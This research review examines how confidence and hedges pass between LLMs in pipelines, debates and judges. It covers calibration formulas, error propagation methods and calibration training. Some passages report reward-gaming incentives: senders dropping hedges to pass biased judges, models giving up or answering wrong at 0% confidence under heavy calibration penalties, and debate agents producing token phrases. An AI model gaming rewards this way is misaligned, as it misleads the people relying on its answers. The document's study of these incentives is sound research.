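*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) tested what happens when the other party states a probability for its particular answer, which it did not do in either of these experiments. The study used eight open models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The prompt made it look as if the model had already given a percentage for a claim, such as that bats are blind. It then showed another participant's percentage and asked the model for an updated one. The 73,080 exchanges combined seven starting percentages, seven peer percentages and 45 claims. A third of the claims were true, a third false and a third unsettled.

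The weight that a model gives to its peer is

weight = (new figure − own figure) / (peer's figure − own figure)

If a model starts at 50%, sees a peer's 80% and answers 65%, the weight is 0.5. If it answers 40%, the weight is −0.33, because it moved away from the peer's figure. In exchanges where the model's starting figure and the peer's were at least about 30 points apart, 5% to 24% of the updates had a negative weight, depending on the model.

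Dhayalkar treats this as a failure of classical theories in which agents average their opinions, but averaging isn't always right. If two independent sources start from even odds and put a claim at 80% and 60%, the combined probability is 86%, so the first source should raise its figure, moving away from the second. This can explain only a small part of the result, because such a move is seldom justified when the figures are as far apart as the models' were. Another part probably comes from drift, since the models also changed their figures when the prompt asked them to reconsider without showing them a peer's message.

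Llama 3.1 8B's response also depended on whether the claim was true. It raised the two parties' average by 19 points on true claims and lowered it by 9 on false ones, so it was partly using its own knowledge. Qwen2.5 0.5B raised the average by 23 points on true claims and 25 on false ones, which suggests that it mostly just agreed.

The wording around a percentage also affects how a model responds to it, so giving a number doesn't remove the effect of verbal confidence. The peer in the experiment could state the same number neutrally, say that it was "certain about this one", or say that it was "just guessing". Dhayalkar fitted a rule to each model's responses and used it to simulate groups of 10,000 agents that repeatedly exchanged figures. With the rule for Qwen2.5 7B, the average belief ended at 76% with neutral wording, 48% with assertive wording and 49% with hedged wording. A longer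 neutral message gave 73%, so length wasn't the main cause of the difference.

### Judges that mark down hedges

Some receiving models grade an answer instead of using it. Developers use these judges to compare systems, choose among candidate answers and provide the reward in training. A judge can reasonably treat a hedge as a sign that an answer is less reliable, unless it has the correct answer to compare against.

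*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced the benchmark EMBER, an early test of the second case. The LLM judges received a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and had to label the model's answer correct or incorrect. The researchers then added hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" to the same answers. The table shows how often each judge accepted GPT-4's correct answers.

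| Judge | Without a hedge | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |

Hedges didn't affect human judges, whose verdicts were right 87.3% of the time without hedges and 87.0% with them. In a separate comparison without reference answers, Llama 3 70B preferred a stronger model's answers to a weaker model's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time when the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's answers.

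More recent judges also penalize hedged answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, which score answers during training, and most were close to the state of the art. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong answer dropped by 22.6% on average. All five also preferred a wrong answer without a hedge to the same wrong answer with one, although the hedged version is less misleading.

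In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 judges for 12 biases, including a preference for assertive answers. They found significant biases overall, which varied a good deal from judge to judge.

The bias against hedges may be fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues found a direction in the reward models' internal representations that separates hedged from direct answers, and removed it. The reward models then scored direct answers higher on questions where they could distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and hedged answers higher where they couldn't.

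### Why a sender would stop hedging

A judge that penalizes hedges gives the upstream model a reason to leave them out, however unsure it is. In the EMBER test, GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of correct answers without a hedge and 73.7% with one. It also wrongly accepted 17.9% of incorrect answers without a hedge and 11.4% with one. If an answer is right with probability p, its chance of acceptance is

without a hedge: 0.927p + 0.179(1 − p)

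with a hedge: 0.737p + 0.114(1 − p)

Whatever its probability p of being right, an answer is more likely to pass without a hedge than with one. An answer with a 50% chance of being right passes 55% of the time without a hedge and 43% with one. A model therefore improves an answer's chance of passing by leaving out the hedge, even when it assigns the answer no chance of being right.

If one stage of a pipeline writes several answers and a judge picks the best, the judge will tend to choose answers without hedges, so the next stage will receive fewer signs of doubt than the first stage wrote. This can happen without any training, and training models on scores like the judge's can reduce hedging further. Such training is a suspected reason why models rarely hedge unless asked.

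Numeric confidence can also influence how a model scores a response. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Leng and colleagues in which reward models gave the same response a higher score when a higher written confidence followed it. Scoring like this gives a model an incentive to overstate its confidence. The Brier score doesn't, because a model gets the lowest expected penalty by stating its true chance of being right. But computing the Brier score requires knowing whether the answer was right, and a judge inside a working pipeline usually has no reference answer.

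### Debates with the scores shown

In a debate system, several models answer the same question, read each other's answers and reasons, and answer again, so each model is both a sender and a receiver. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) analyzes an idealized agent that weights each peer's vote by the confidence that peer states. Developers can train models to use their peers' confidence, but Lin and Hooi (2025) relied on the prompt alone in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*. They instructed the models in their system, ConfMAD, to pay special attention to each other's scores and to examine an answer further if its score was low.

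GPT-4o mini debated either Llama 3.1 70B or Phi-4 for two rounds after both models gave initial answers. In two conditions, each model saw the other's confidence scores, given as written percentages in one and readouts in the other. Software calibrated both kinds of score before the other model saw them. In a third condition, the models saw no confidence scores.

The table shows the accuracy of each model's own final answer, averaged over four sets of questions in math, reasoning and general knowledge. The overall accuracy of the debates isn't a fair comparison because the system chose between the models' answers differently with and without scores. With scores, it chose the answer with the highest confidence. Without them, it took a majority vote, which is random when two models disagree. The better method of choosing could therefore improve overall accuracy even if neither model had used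 the other's score.

| Model | No scores | Readouts | Written percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, with Llama | 72% | 73% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69% | 73% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini, with Phi | 74% | 78% | 77% |
| Phi-4 | 75% | 78% | 78% |

Both models in each pair improved on all four sets of questions, by 1 to 8 points. This suggests they used the scores, but it's weaker evidence than Chatterjee and colleagues' control, because Lin and Hooi didn't test scores that belonged to other answers. The instruction to examine doubtful answers more closely could have helped by itself.

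Even without calibration, debates with written percentages had higher overall accuracy than debates without scores in seven of eight comparisons, although this measure includes the gain from choosing the final answer by confidence.

Uncalibrated readouts were riskier. When GPT-4o mini and Phi disagreed on general-knowledge questions and only one of them was right, the right one had the higher readout in 61% of cases at the start. After one round of debate, this fell to 27%, so the wrong model usually had the higher one. The more closely a receiver follows such readouts, the worse it does. With one common calibration method, the right model had the higher readout in 67% of cases at the start and 58% after one round. Overall accuracy in these debates was 80.1% with uncalibrated readouts, 80.5% with no readouts and 83.5% with calibrated readouts.

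Even with well-calibrated confidence scores, debate didn't always make a model more accurate than it was alone. On a set of long arithmetic problems, Phi answered 76% correctly by itself. When it debated the weaker GPT-4o mini, its accuracy fell to 69% without scores and was 74% or 76% with them.

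## How do doubt and error build up over several stages?

A pipeline's final answer is often less reliable than any of the stages that produced it. How much less depends largely on whether the stages tend to fail on the same questions and whether later stages catch earlier errors. Measuring each stage's accuracy separately doesn't reveal either of these.

### Five stages at 90%

Suppose the factory report takes five steps: choosing an archive, finding an article, extracting the date, matching it to the right factory and writing the sentence. If every step has to be right, each is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the sentence is right with probability

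0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

For 90% at the end, each stage would have to be right about 98% of the time.

Independence is a strong assumption, because all five stages work on the same question and often use the same model. The chain rule of probability does without it. If Yₜ means that stage t is right, then

P(all five right) = P(Y₁) × P(Y₂ | Y₁) × … × P(Y₅ | Y₁, …, Y₄)

Each factor is a stage's accuracy in the runs where every earlier stage was right. This can differ from the stage's overall accuracy, which is the figure developers usually have.

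If five stages are each right on 90% of questions, and an error at any stage makes the final answer wrong, the pipeline can be right anywhere from 50% to 90% of the time, depending on how much the errors overlap. It is right 90% of the time if all five stages fail on the same questions, and 50% of the time if no two stages fail on the same question.

For two stages, the correlation ρ between their successes settles the matter. Lin and colleagues give the formula

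P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two stages each have a 90% chance of being correct, the probability that both are correct is 0.81 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between one stage being correct and the other being correct. A correlation of 0.5 therefore raises the probability from 81% to 85.5%. With more than two stages, the correlations between all the pairs are not enough to determine the probability that every stage is correct.

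### Why calibrated stages don't make a calibrated pipeline

Dependence between stages also means that multiplying their calibrated confidence figures may not give a calibrated result. Lin and colleagues show this with a two-stage agent and a fair coin. If both stages succeed on heads and fail on tails, each is right half the time, so a constant confidence of 50% is perfectly calibrated for each stage. The product is 25%, but the agent succeeds 50% of the time. If the second stage succeeds on tails instead, both stages are still calibrated and the product is still 25%, but the agent never succeeds.

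Multiplying step accuracies underestimates the share of error-free runs when errors cluster in the same runs. Lin and colleagues measured this in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has up to 50 steps to complete a task. They counted a step as an error if it increased the distance to the goal, as calculated by a planner that comes with the simulation. For Qwen3.5-9B, the product of the step accuracies implied that 49% of runs would be free of errors after 20 steps, but the actual share was 62%. After 50 steps, the implied share was 14% and the actual share was 27%.

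Overconfidence has the opposite effect. In another test, the same researchers had a model answer chains of four unrelated questions and multiplied its stated confidences. The calibration error rose from 0.16 to 0.20 for single questions to between 0.36 and 0.53 for whole chains. Errors measurably clustered in only one of the four conditions, and even there overconfidence had about ten times as large an effect as dependence. Correcting each stage's stated confidence therefore probably matters more on short chains than modelling how the stages depend on each other, though both matter on runs as long as ALFWorld's.

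### Checking and recovery

Multiplying the accuracies of the stages leaves out any correction of errors. Suppose a check after each stage corrects half of the wrong results. This raises each stage's accuracy from 90% to 95%, and the accuracy over five stages from 59% to 77%. If the check also spoils 2% of the right results, the final figure drops to 70%, and if it spoils 5.6% of them, the benefit disappears.

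Recovering from an error also uses up time and budget. In about 60% of the ALFWorld runs with an error, the agent later returned to the point it had reached before the first error. Yet Qwen3.5-9B completed the task in only 10% of the runs with an error, compared with 51% of all runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 8% and 32%. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower completion rates to the steps the agents spent undoing errors, though harder tasks probably also produced more errors.

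A rule to check any step with low confidence would have missed many of these errors, because each model's stated confidence in its action averaged about 85% at the first wrong step.

### When every reader misreads the same word

A small difference in how readers interpret a word compounds over several stages. If five necessary stages each mark their result "likely" and the reader takes this to mean 70%, the combined probability is 0.7⁵, or 17%. If the reader takes it to mean 80%, the result is 33%, about twice as high. People's readings of "likely" differ by far more than ten percentage points.

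Errors partly cancel when some readings are too high and others too low. If the reading at each of five stages is 70% or 80% at random, the product averages 24% and usually lies within a few points of that. A pipeline that uses one model to interpret every handoff doesn't get this benefit, because the model tends to misread a confidence word in the same direction each time.

### When the same doubt shrinks at every handoff

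Stages may also pass along a single claim without adding new ones. There are then no probabilities to multiply, but each stage may overstate the confidence it received. This effect is easiest to follow in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which are zero at p = 50% and grow without limit as p approaches 100%.

Suppose a claim is 70% likely, and each stage doubles its log-odds without any new evidence. The initial odds are 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33. Doubling the log-odds squares the odds, so the first stage gives odds of 5.44, or a probability of about 84%. The second stage raises the probability to 97%, and the third raises it to 99.9%.

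When two models each assign an answer a 70% probability, adding their log-odds gives a combined probability of 84%. This is too high if the models rely on the same evidence.

Elahi and colleagues measured how much such sums should count. In their system, two models answer a question, read each other's reasoning and answer again. A model's second answer replaces its first only if its confidence has risen by more than a fitted threshold. With ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ for the log-odds of the two remaining answers, the system's confidence is

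σ(w(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂)) if the answers agree

σ(w|ℓ₁ − ℓ₂|) if they disagree, in which case the system chooses the more confident one

Setting the weight w to 1 assumes that the models are independent. The researchers fitted w for 30 pairs of models, with two ways of measuring confidence and two versions of the system. The fitted w was below 1 in 118 of the 120 cases, with a median of 0.65. At the median weight, two matching answers with 70% confidence each give a combined confidence of 75%, compared with 84% when w is 1.

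In the main version, the discount reduced the average calibration error from 0.100 to 0.055 with token probabilities and from 0.112 to 0.063 with written figures. The discount is mathematically the same as temperature scaling, so it corrects overconfidence from any source. The 0.65 therefore doesn't measure how much the two models repeated each other. One likely source of overconfidence is the rule for replacing answers, which favors answers whose confidence happens to be too high. The experiments covered only two models and one exchange, so the right discount for a longer chain could be quite different.

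### UProp: how much earlier decisions varied

A stage may be sure of its own work and still produce an unreliable result because its input was doubtful. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, therefore divide the uncertainty about a decision yₜ into the stage's own part and an inherited part:

H(yₜ) = H(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) + I(yₜ; y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

H is entropy, a measure of how widely the possible decisions are spread. The first term on the right is the spread that remains once the earlier decisions are fixed. I is mutual information, the part of the spread that comes from variation in those earlier decisions. Suppose the second model in the factory example gives 1931 in 70% of runs and 1934 in the rest, and the third model always copies the date. The third model adds no uncertainty of its own, so all 0.88 bits of entropy in its output come from the second model.

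Calculating the inherited part exactly would mean running the agent from every combination of earlier decisions, so UProp estimates it from samples. It runs the agent to completion ten times, and at each step it draws ten possible decisions and follows one of them. The spread of the ten decisions gives the step's own uncertainty. For the inherited part, UProp compares each earlier decision that the run followed with the ones it didn't follow. The more their texts differ, the more uncertainty later steps inherit. UProp then adds the two parts, adjusts for the length of the run and averages over the runs.

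Mutual information depends both on how much the earlier candidates varied and on whether they affected the later decision, but UProp's shortcut accounts only for the first. If an agent was unsure which of two archives to search, and both held the same article, UProp would count that uncertainty in later steps even though it makes no difference to the answer. The method also takes a lot of computation, since a five-step task requires 500 sampled decisions.

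Duan and colleagues tested UProp with five models, including GPT-4.1 Nano and DeepSeek-V3. On tasks in a Linux system, it predicted failures with an average AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.75 for the best existing method, which averages the entropy of the steps. On StrategyQA, whose questions require several facts, the figures were 0.63 and 0.59. Removing the inherited part lowered UProp's AUROC on the Linux tasks to 0.72. That drop overstates the inherited part's contribution, because averaging the entropy also leaves it out and still reached 0.75.

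Inherited uncertainty made up most of the total after the first few steps, partly because the method adds an inherited term for each earlier step.

### PropUQ-MAS: how likely a stage is to accept an error

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, work with probabilities of error instead of entropy, and need only one run. In their model, a stage's result is wrong if the stage makes a mistake of its own or accepts a wrong message from an earlier one. With u for the probability of the stage's own mistake, rₚ for the total risk of sender p, and αₚ for the probability that the stage accepts that sender's message if it is wrong, the stage's total risk is

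r = 1 − (1 − u) × (1 − α₁r₁) × (1 − α₂r₂) × …

with one factor for each sender. The formula assumes that all these events are independent. In practice, u comes from the stage's confidence, and the stage itself reports how far it accepted each message.

In a chain where each stage has a 10% chance of its own mistake, the total risk develops as follows.

| Share of wrong messages accepted | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
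|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 19% | 27% | 34% | 41% |
| Half | 10% | 14.5% | 16.5% | 17.4% | 17.8% |
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The first row matches the simple product, since a 41% risk of error leaves a 59% chance of a correct result. In the second row, each stage removes half of the risk it receives, so the risk levels off at about 18% as the chain grows.

Liu and colleagues give an example with a math problem: four painters each work three-eighths of a day, every day for three weeks, and the question is how many hours each one works. The answer is 189. Two models wrongly divided this by four and got 47.25, with stated uncertainties of 0.20 and 0.30. A third got 189, with an uncertainty of 0.05. A summarizing model accepted the two wrong answers at 0.90 each and the right one at 0.30, and was only 10% unsure of its own work. The formula gives

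1 − 0.90 × (1 − 0.18) × (1 − 0.27) × (1 − 0.015) = 0.469

The raised figure is a useful warning here, but the formula would also have raised it if all three models had been right. It assumes that an error by any one sender would make the result wrong, even when the senders independently report the same fact. If three models agree on an answer and each has a 10% risk of error, the formula puts the inherited risk at 27%, although their agreement is a reason for more confidence.

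The tests used systems of four agents in three arrangements, with Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, on math, medical and coding questions. PropUQ-MAS detected errors in the final answer better than the last agent's own confidence did in most cases, raising AUROC by a median of 7%. For Qwen3-8B's written confidence in a sequential system, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.79 on medical questions. For the smaller Qwen3-4B on math questions, it rose only from 0.47 to 0.50, which is no better than chance.

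Most of this benefit seems to come from including upstream risk at all. When the researchers assumed that every stage accepted every message in full, Qwen3-8B's result of 0.79 on medical questions hardly changed. The acceptance scores are still informative, because receivers of a wrong answer repeated it 5% of the time when they reported the least acceptance and 97% of the time when they reported the most.

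### When a receiver overrides its sender

PropUQ-MAS has no term for a receiver that rejects a correct message. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, add one by learning two effects for each exchange. One is the change in the receiver's log-odds of error if the sender was right (δ⁰), and the other is the change if the sender was wrong (δ¹). The estimate weights them by the sender's risk:

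r = σ(b + (1 − rₚ)δ⁰ + rₚδ¹)

Here b is the receiver's own log-odds of error. Suppose b is −1 and the receiver replaced the sender's date with a different one. This change raises the receiver's risk of error if the sender was right (δ⁰ = 2) and lowers it if the sender was wrong (δ¹ = −1). The receiver's risk is 67% if the sender's risk was 10%, but only 20% if the sender's risk was 80%.

The system learns these effects from runs with known answers and reads the messages, so it can only score a stage after that stage has written its output. Ganguly and colleagues tested it on four-agent systems with small Qwen3 models of up to 4 billion parameters. On math and medical questions, its AUROC for final errors was on average about 0.05 higher than that of a similar model that was given the receiver's output but not the messages sent to the receiver. In most comparisons, it also did better than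 PropUQ-MAS, which needs no training examples. But with the largest model in sequential systems, PropUQ-MAS did better on all three datasets when both methods started from token probabilities or entropy.

Knowing what happened more than one stage back helped a little in these experiments. In sequential systems, replacing the sender's total risk with the risk from its own signals alone lowered the average AUROC from 0.655 to 0.631. A developer who can't track risk through the whole pipeline may therefore get much of the benefit by checking each exchange between neighboring stages.

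### Which estimates predict failure?

Before building any of these systems, a developer could ask the agent at each step how likely it is to succeed in the end. Lin and colleagues compared this forecast with the product of the agent's confidences in its separate steps and a simple model that used only the number of steps taken so far. The table gives the AUROC for predicting success. In HotpotQA, the agent had at most six steps to search for information and answer a question.

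| Task and model | Forecast of success | Product of step confidences | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5 32B | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

In ALFWorld, counting steps worked best because successful runs ended early, while failing ones continued toward the limit. Llama's forecast was misleading because it tended to be higher in runs that failed. In HotpotQA, none of the three signals was much better than chance. That result may be the better guide for a pipeline with a fixed number of stages, where the step count can't distinguish successful runs from failing ones.

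The forecasts also became more overconfident at later steps. In HotpotQA, the average forecast was 17 points below the success rate at the first step and 32 points above it at the sixth. Selection explains at least part of this, because runs that go well end early and leave mostly runs that are going badly. Even a model that always forecast 70% would look increasingly overconfident. A single calibration error for all steps hides the change because the early and late errors offset each other.

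A stronger model didn't solve the problem. On the same questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right more often than Qwen2.5 32B (72% vs. 66%), but its forecasts had about twice the calibration error.

### When stages exchange evidence

A chain of stages can also reduce doubt if each stage has evidence that the others lack. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) proves that on one such task, agents that exchange probabilities eventually use all of the evidence, while agents that exchange only decisions stop making progress before reaching that point.

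Two agents, A and B, have to decide between yes and no. In a version with three clues, each worth +1 or −1, A has b₁ and b₃, and B has b₂. The probability that yes is right is

p = 0.5 + 0.20b₁ + 0.15b₁b₂ + 0.10b₁b₂b₃

Suppose b₁ and b₃ are +1 and b₂ is −1. Then p is 45%, so the right decision is no.

| Round | Speaker | If they exchange probabilities | If they exchange decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
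| 1 | A | 70% | yes |
| 2 | B | 55% | yes |
| 3 | A | 45%, so no | yes |

If the agents exchange probabilities, B can tell from A's 70% that b₁ is +1, and A can tell from B's 55% that b₂ is −1. If they exchange decisions instead, B's "yes" could stand for 55% or 85%, so A learns nothing from it and stays at 70%. Agents that exchange decisions miss the best choice for a quarter of all combinations of clues.

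The theorem assumes that both agents know the formula, update by Bayes' rule without error and send exact figures. It also requires every combination of clues to lead to a different probability, so that the number encodes the evidence. With the weights that Shi and colleagues suggest (1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on), there are eight possible probabilities in the third round and 128 in the seventh. A scale of seven words could not distinguish all the probabilities in the third round, and whole percentages could not do so in the seventh. Evidence in real tasks rarely fits such a code, so the theorem shows only what a probability can carry in principle.

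The result also breaks if the agents distort their figures. The researchers describe the probability that an agent reports in round k as

reported pₖ = 0.5 + c(pₖ − 0.5) + λ(pₖ₋₁ − 0.5)

An agent is overconfident when c is above 1 and underconfident when c is below 1, and it defers to the previous speaker when λ is positive. In the example, if c and λ are both 1, B reports 75% instead of 55%. B's correct figure can only be 15%, 45%, 55% or 85%, so A interprets 75% as 85%, concludes that b₂ is +1 and ends up 95% sure of the wrong decision. Underconfidence can mislead A too. If B's correct figure is 85% and c is 0.5 with no deference, B reports 67.5%, which A interprets as 55%.

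Shi and colleagues show that a correction fitted on past runs can undo distortions such as overconfidence and deference if it uses both the reported probability and the previous speaker's message. They tested it by having two agents solve a maze together when each could see only half of the map. Small models trained for the task improved over four rounds when they exchanged probabilities but not when they exchanged moves. Adding artificial overconfidence and deference eliminated this advantage, and the correction restored nearly all of it.

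GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 and two small GPT-5.4 models gained little or nothing from exchanging written probabilities instead of moves. Correcting the probabilities at least doubled the average success rate after four rounds, but the mazes made this easier. The exit was at the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4 nano, a crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with an even split between down and right worked about as well as the full correction. Only GPT-5 did slightly better with the correction than with the rule.

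## Can models be trained to send calibrated confidence and to use it?

Training works for both sides of a handoff, at least with small models and questions that have checkable answers. A sender can learn to state well-calibrated confidence figures with little loss of accuracy, and a receiver can learn to search again when the sender's figure is low. In the most detailed pipeline experiment, training both sides raised accuracy from 47.5% to 59.0%, but about half of that gain came from calibration training alone, with no confidence passed between the models.

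### Why a Brier reward favors honest figures

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same score as a well-founded answer, and the model's stated confidence has no effect on the score.

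A Brier penalty changes this. Suppose an answer is right with probability p and the model states a confidence of q. The expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The choice of q affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when q = p. If the date in the factory example has a 70% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.25 for stating 90%. Statisticians call a score that rewards honesty in this way a proper scoring rule. Another is the logarithmic score, which gives a penalty of −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one.

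However, the remaining term, p(1 − p), is also zero when p = 0. A model can therefore avoid the penalty entirely by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by adding 1 to the reward for a right answer. With honest confidence, the expected reward is then

p − p(1 − p) = p²

This rises with p, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer and stating that answer's true probability.

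If the confidence penalty is too large relative to the reward for a correct answer, the model can get a higher reward by giving up than by answering. When the Brier penalty counts double, the expected reward is p(2p − 1), where p is the chance of being right. This is negative when p is below 50%, so the model would do better to write "Unknown" with 0% confidence. With an equally weighted logarithmic penalty, giving up is better whenever p is below about 65%.

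Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tested whether models learn this trick. The table shows Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy on HotpotQA questions after they removed some of the source texts.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier, equal weight | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
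| Correctness, with Brier counted double | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The losses were proportionally largest on the hard questions, where giving up most often gives the higher score. Doubling the weight of the Brier score did no visible harm on one set of math problems but reduced accuracy to almost zero on another. The formula therefore shows when the incentive exists, but not whether a model will learn to act on it during training.

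Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, and the trained models' confidence figures mostly shifted as intended. A developer could use the first kind of reward to train a sender whose overconfidence would be especially harmful downstream.

### RLCR: one model that learns to state its confidence

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For two-thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them. The model gave an answer, wrote an analysis of what could be wrong with it, and then gave a confidence between 0 and 1.

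| Test questions and reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Six other datasets, correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Six other datasets, RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness apparently stated close to 100% confidence almost every time, since its calibration error equals its error rate. Much of RLCR's improvement in Brier score on HotpotQA came from lowering confidence across the board. Stating 62% for every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.235, so only about 0.025 of the improvement required the model to state higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

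On the other datasets, the calibration error was 0.21, about half the untrained model's 0.40 but still too large to rely on a fixed threshold such as "search again below 60%". When Damani and colleagues trained the model on math instead, the calibration error on math questions fell from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy was almost the same with both rewards.

The reward had a larger effect than the written analysis. Leaving out the analysis at test time raised RLCR's calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09 and shortened its responses by more than half. Asking the model trained only for correctness to write an analysis lowered its error from 0.37 to 0.34.

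Training can produce useful confidence figures without a Brier term. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds rewards for coverage, the share of questions a system can answer while keeping its errors within a set tolerance. With those rewards, removing the Brier term had little effect or helped.

### Training a speaker for its listener

RLCR's reward does not depend on what a reader does with the stated confidence. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) had already tried to include the reader. A speaker model wrote ten free-form answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions. The researchers then deleted the answer itself from each response, so that a listener model had to accept or reject it based on how confident the rest sounded.

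They then trained the speaker to prefer outcomes in which the listener accepted a right answer or rejected a wrong one. Rejecting a right answer ranked lower, and accepting a wrong answer ranked lowest.

For Mistral 7B, the AUROC of the listener's judgments rose from 0.54 to 0.74, compared with 0.58 when the researchers trained the speaker only to be right. Five people then judged answers to questions they couldn't answer themselves. They accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model than from the original (17 and 32), and about as many right answers (30 and 31).

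Some of this improvement probably came from answers such as "I'm not sure", which are easy to reject. On the larger automatic test, the trained model gave no usable answer to 25% of the questions, up from less than 1%. It also learned to sound more authoritative when it was right, in one case by adding "Duh" to a correct answer about Pearl Harbor.

LACIE is unusual in training a model's words and tone, as well as its numeric confidence, for their effect on a reader. But it trains only the speaker, not the listener, so it doesn't teach a receiving model to use hedges better.

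### Teaching debaters to use each other's scores

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, from January 2026, trains models to send calibrated confidence and to use it in debates between five copies of one model. The first stage uses a logarithmic reward to train the model to state its confidence from 0 to 10. On a set of hard questions, this reduced Qwen2.5 7B's calibration error from 0.22 to 0.15 and raised its AUROC from 0.58 to 0.75.

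In the second stage, the model sees the other copies' answers and scores, and earns a reward when its revised answer is right and its score is well calibrated. If two copies give the right answer with a score of 9 and three give the same wrong answer with a score of 3, the right answer has 40% of the votes but 67% of the total confidence. Choi and colleagues showed in 2025 that in an idealized debate, counting votes leaves the expected belief in the right answer unchanged from round to round. The new paper proves that weighting votes by confidence raises this expected belief if more confident answers are right more often.

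The table shows accuracy averaged over six sets of questions. In the last two rows, the debates started from a deliberately varied selection of answers.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no debate | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Debate without training | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Debate trained with confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Varied start, trained without confidence | 74.0% | 70.0% |
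| Varied start, trained with confidence | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Most of the gain over untrained debate doesn't depend on confidence. The last two rows best isolate the contribution of confidence, and they differ by about two points for Qwen and one for Llama.

During training, some agents stopped responding to the others and wrote only a final answer. The researchers countered this by rewarding phrases such as "I agree" and "skeptical". These phrases show that a model mentioned its peers, but not that it weighed their scores. The study didn't test what happens when the scores are hidden or wrong.

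### MASCAL: training both ends of a handoff

Fan and colleagues ran that test on MASCAL, their retrieval pipeline from October 2026. In its sequential version, one upstream model passes its output to one downstream model.

Both models start from Qwen3-8B. The upstream model trains on half of the questions and is then frozen. It writes reports on the other half, and the downstream model trains on those reports, so it learns from the kinds of mistakes and doubts it will encounter in use.

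Each model's output has two segments. The task segment contains the reasoning, the searches and the answer, and earns a reward if the answer is right. The confidence segment contains an analysis of what could be wrong, and earns a Brier reward. Each reward affects only its own segment. Ma, Wen and colleagues had proposed training accuracy and calibration separately in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), because they found that the two require conflicting changes to the model's parameters. The split also removes the incentive to give a deliberately wrong answer, since a good confidence score no longer reinforces it.

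The confidence c is the readout computed from z, the difference between the raw scores of the reserved high- and low-confidence tokens. With Y = 1 for a right answer and Y = 0 for a wrong one, the calibration loss is

loss = −[Y log c + (1 − Y) log(1 − c)]

Its slope with respect to z is c − Y. A right answer therefore pushes z up in proportion to 1 − c, and a wrong one pushes it down in proportion to c. If answers of a certain kind are right with probability p, the two pushes balance when

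p(1 − c) = (1 − p)c

which means c = p. A written number doesn't allow this direct correction. Because the model samples it as text, training can only make the sampled figure more or less likely, depending on its reward.

Extra weighting teaches the downstream model to use the figure it receives. After the model has written a response, software replaces the upstream confidence with a marker for "unavailable" and recalculates the probability of every token in the same response. With Δₜ for the change in the log probability of token t, the weight of that token in training is

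wₜ = 1 + 0.5(sₜ − s̄), where sₜ = tanh |Δₜ|

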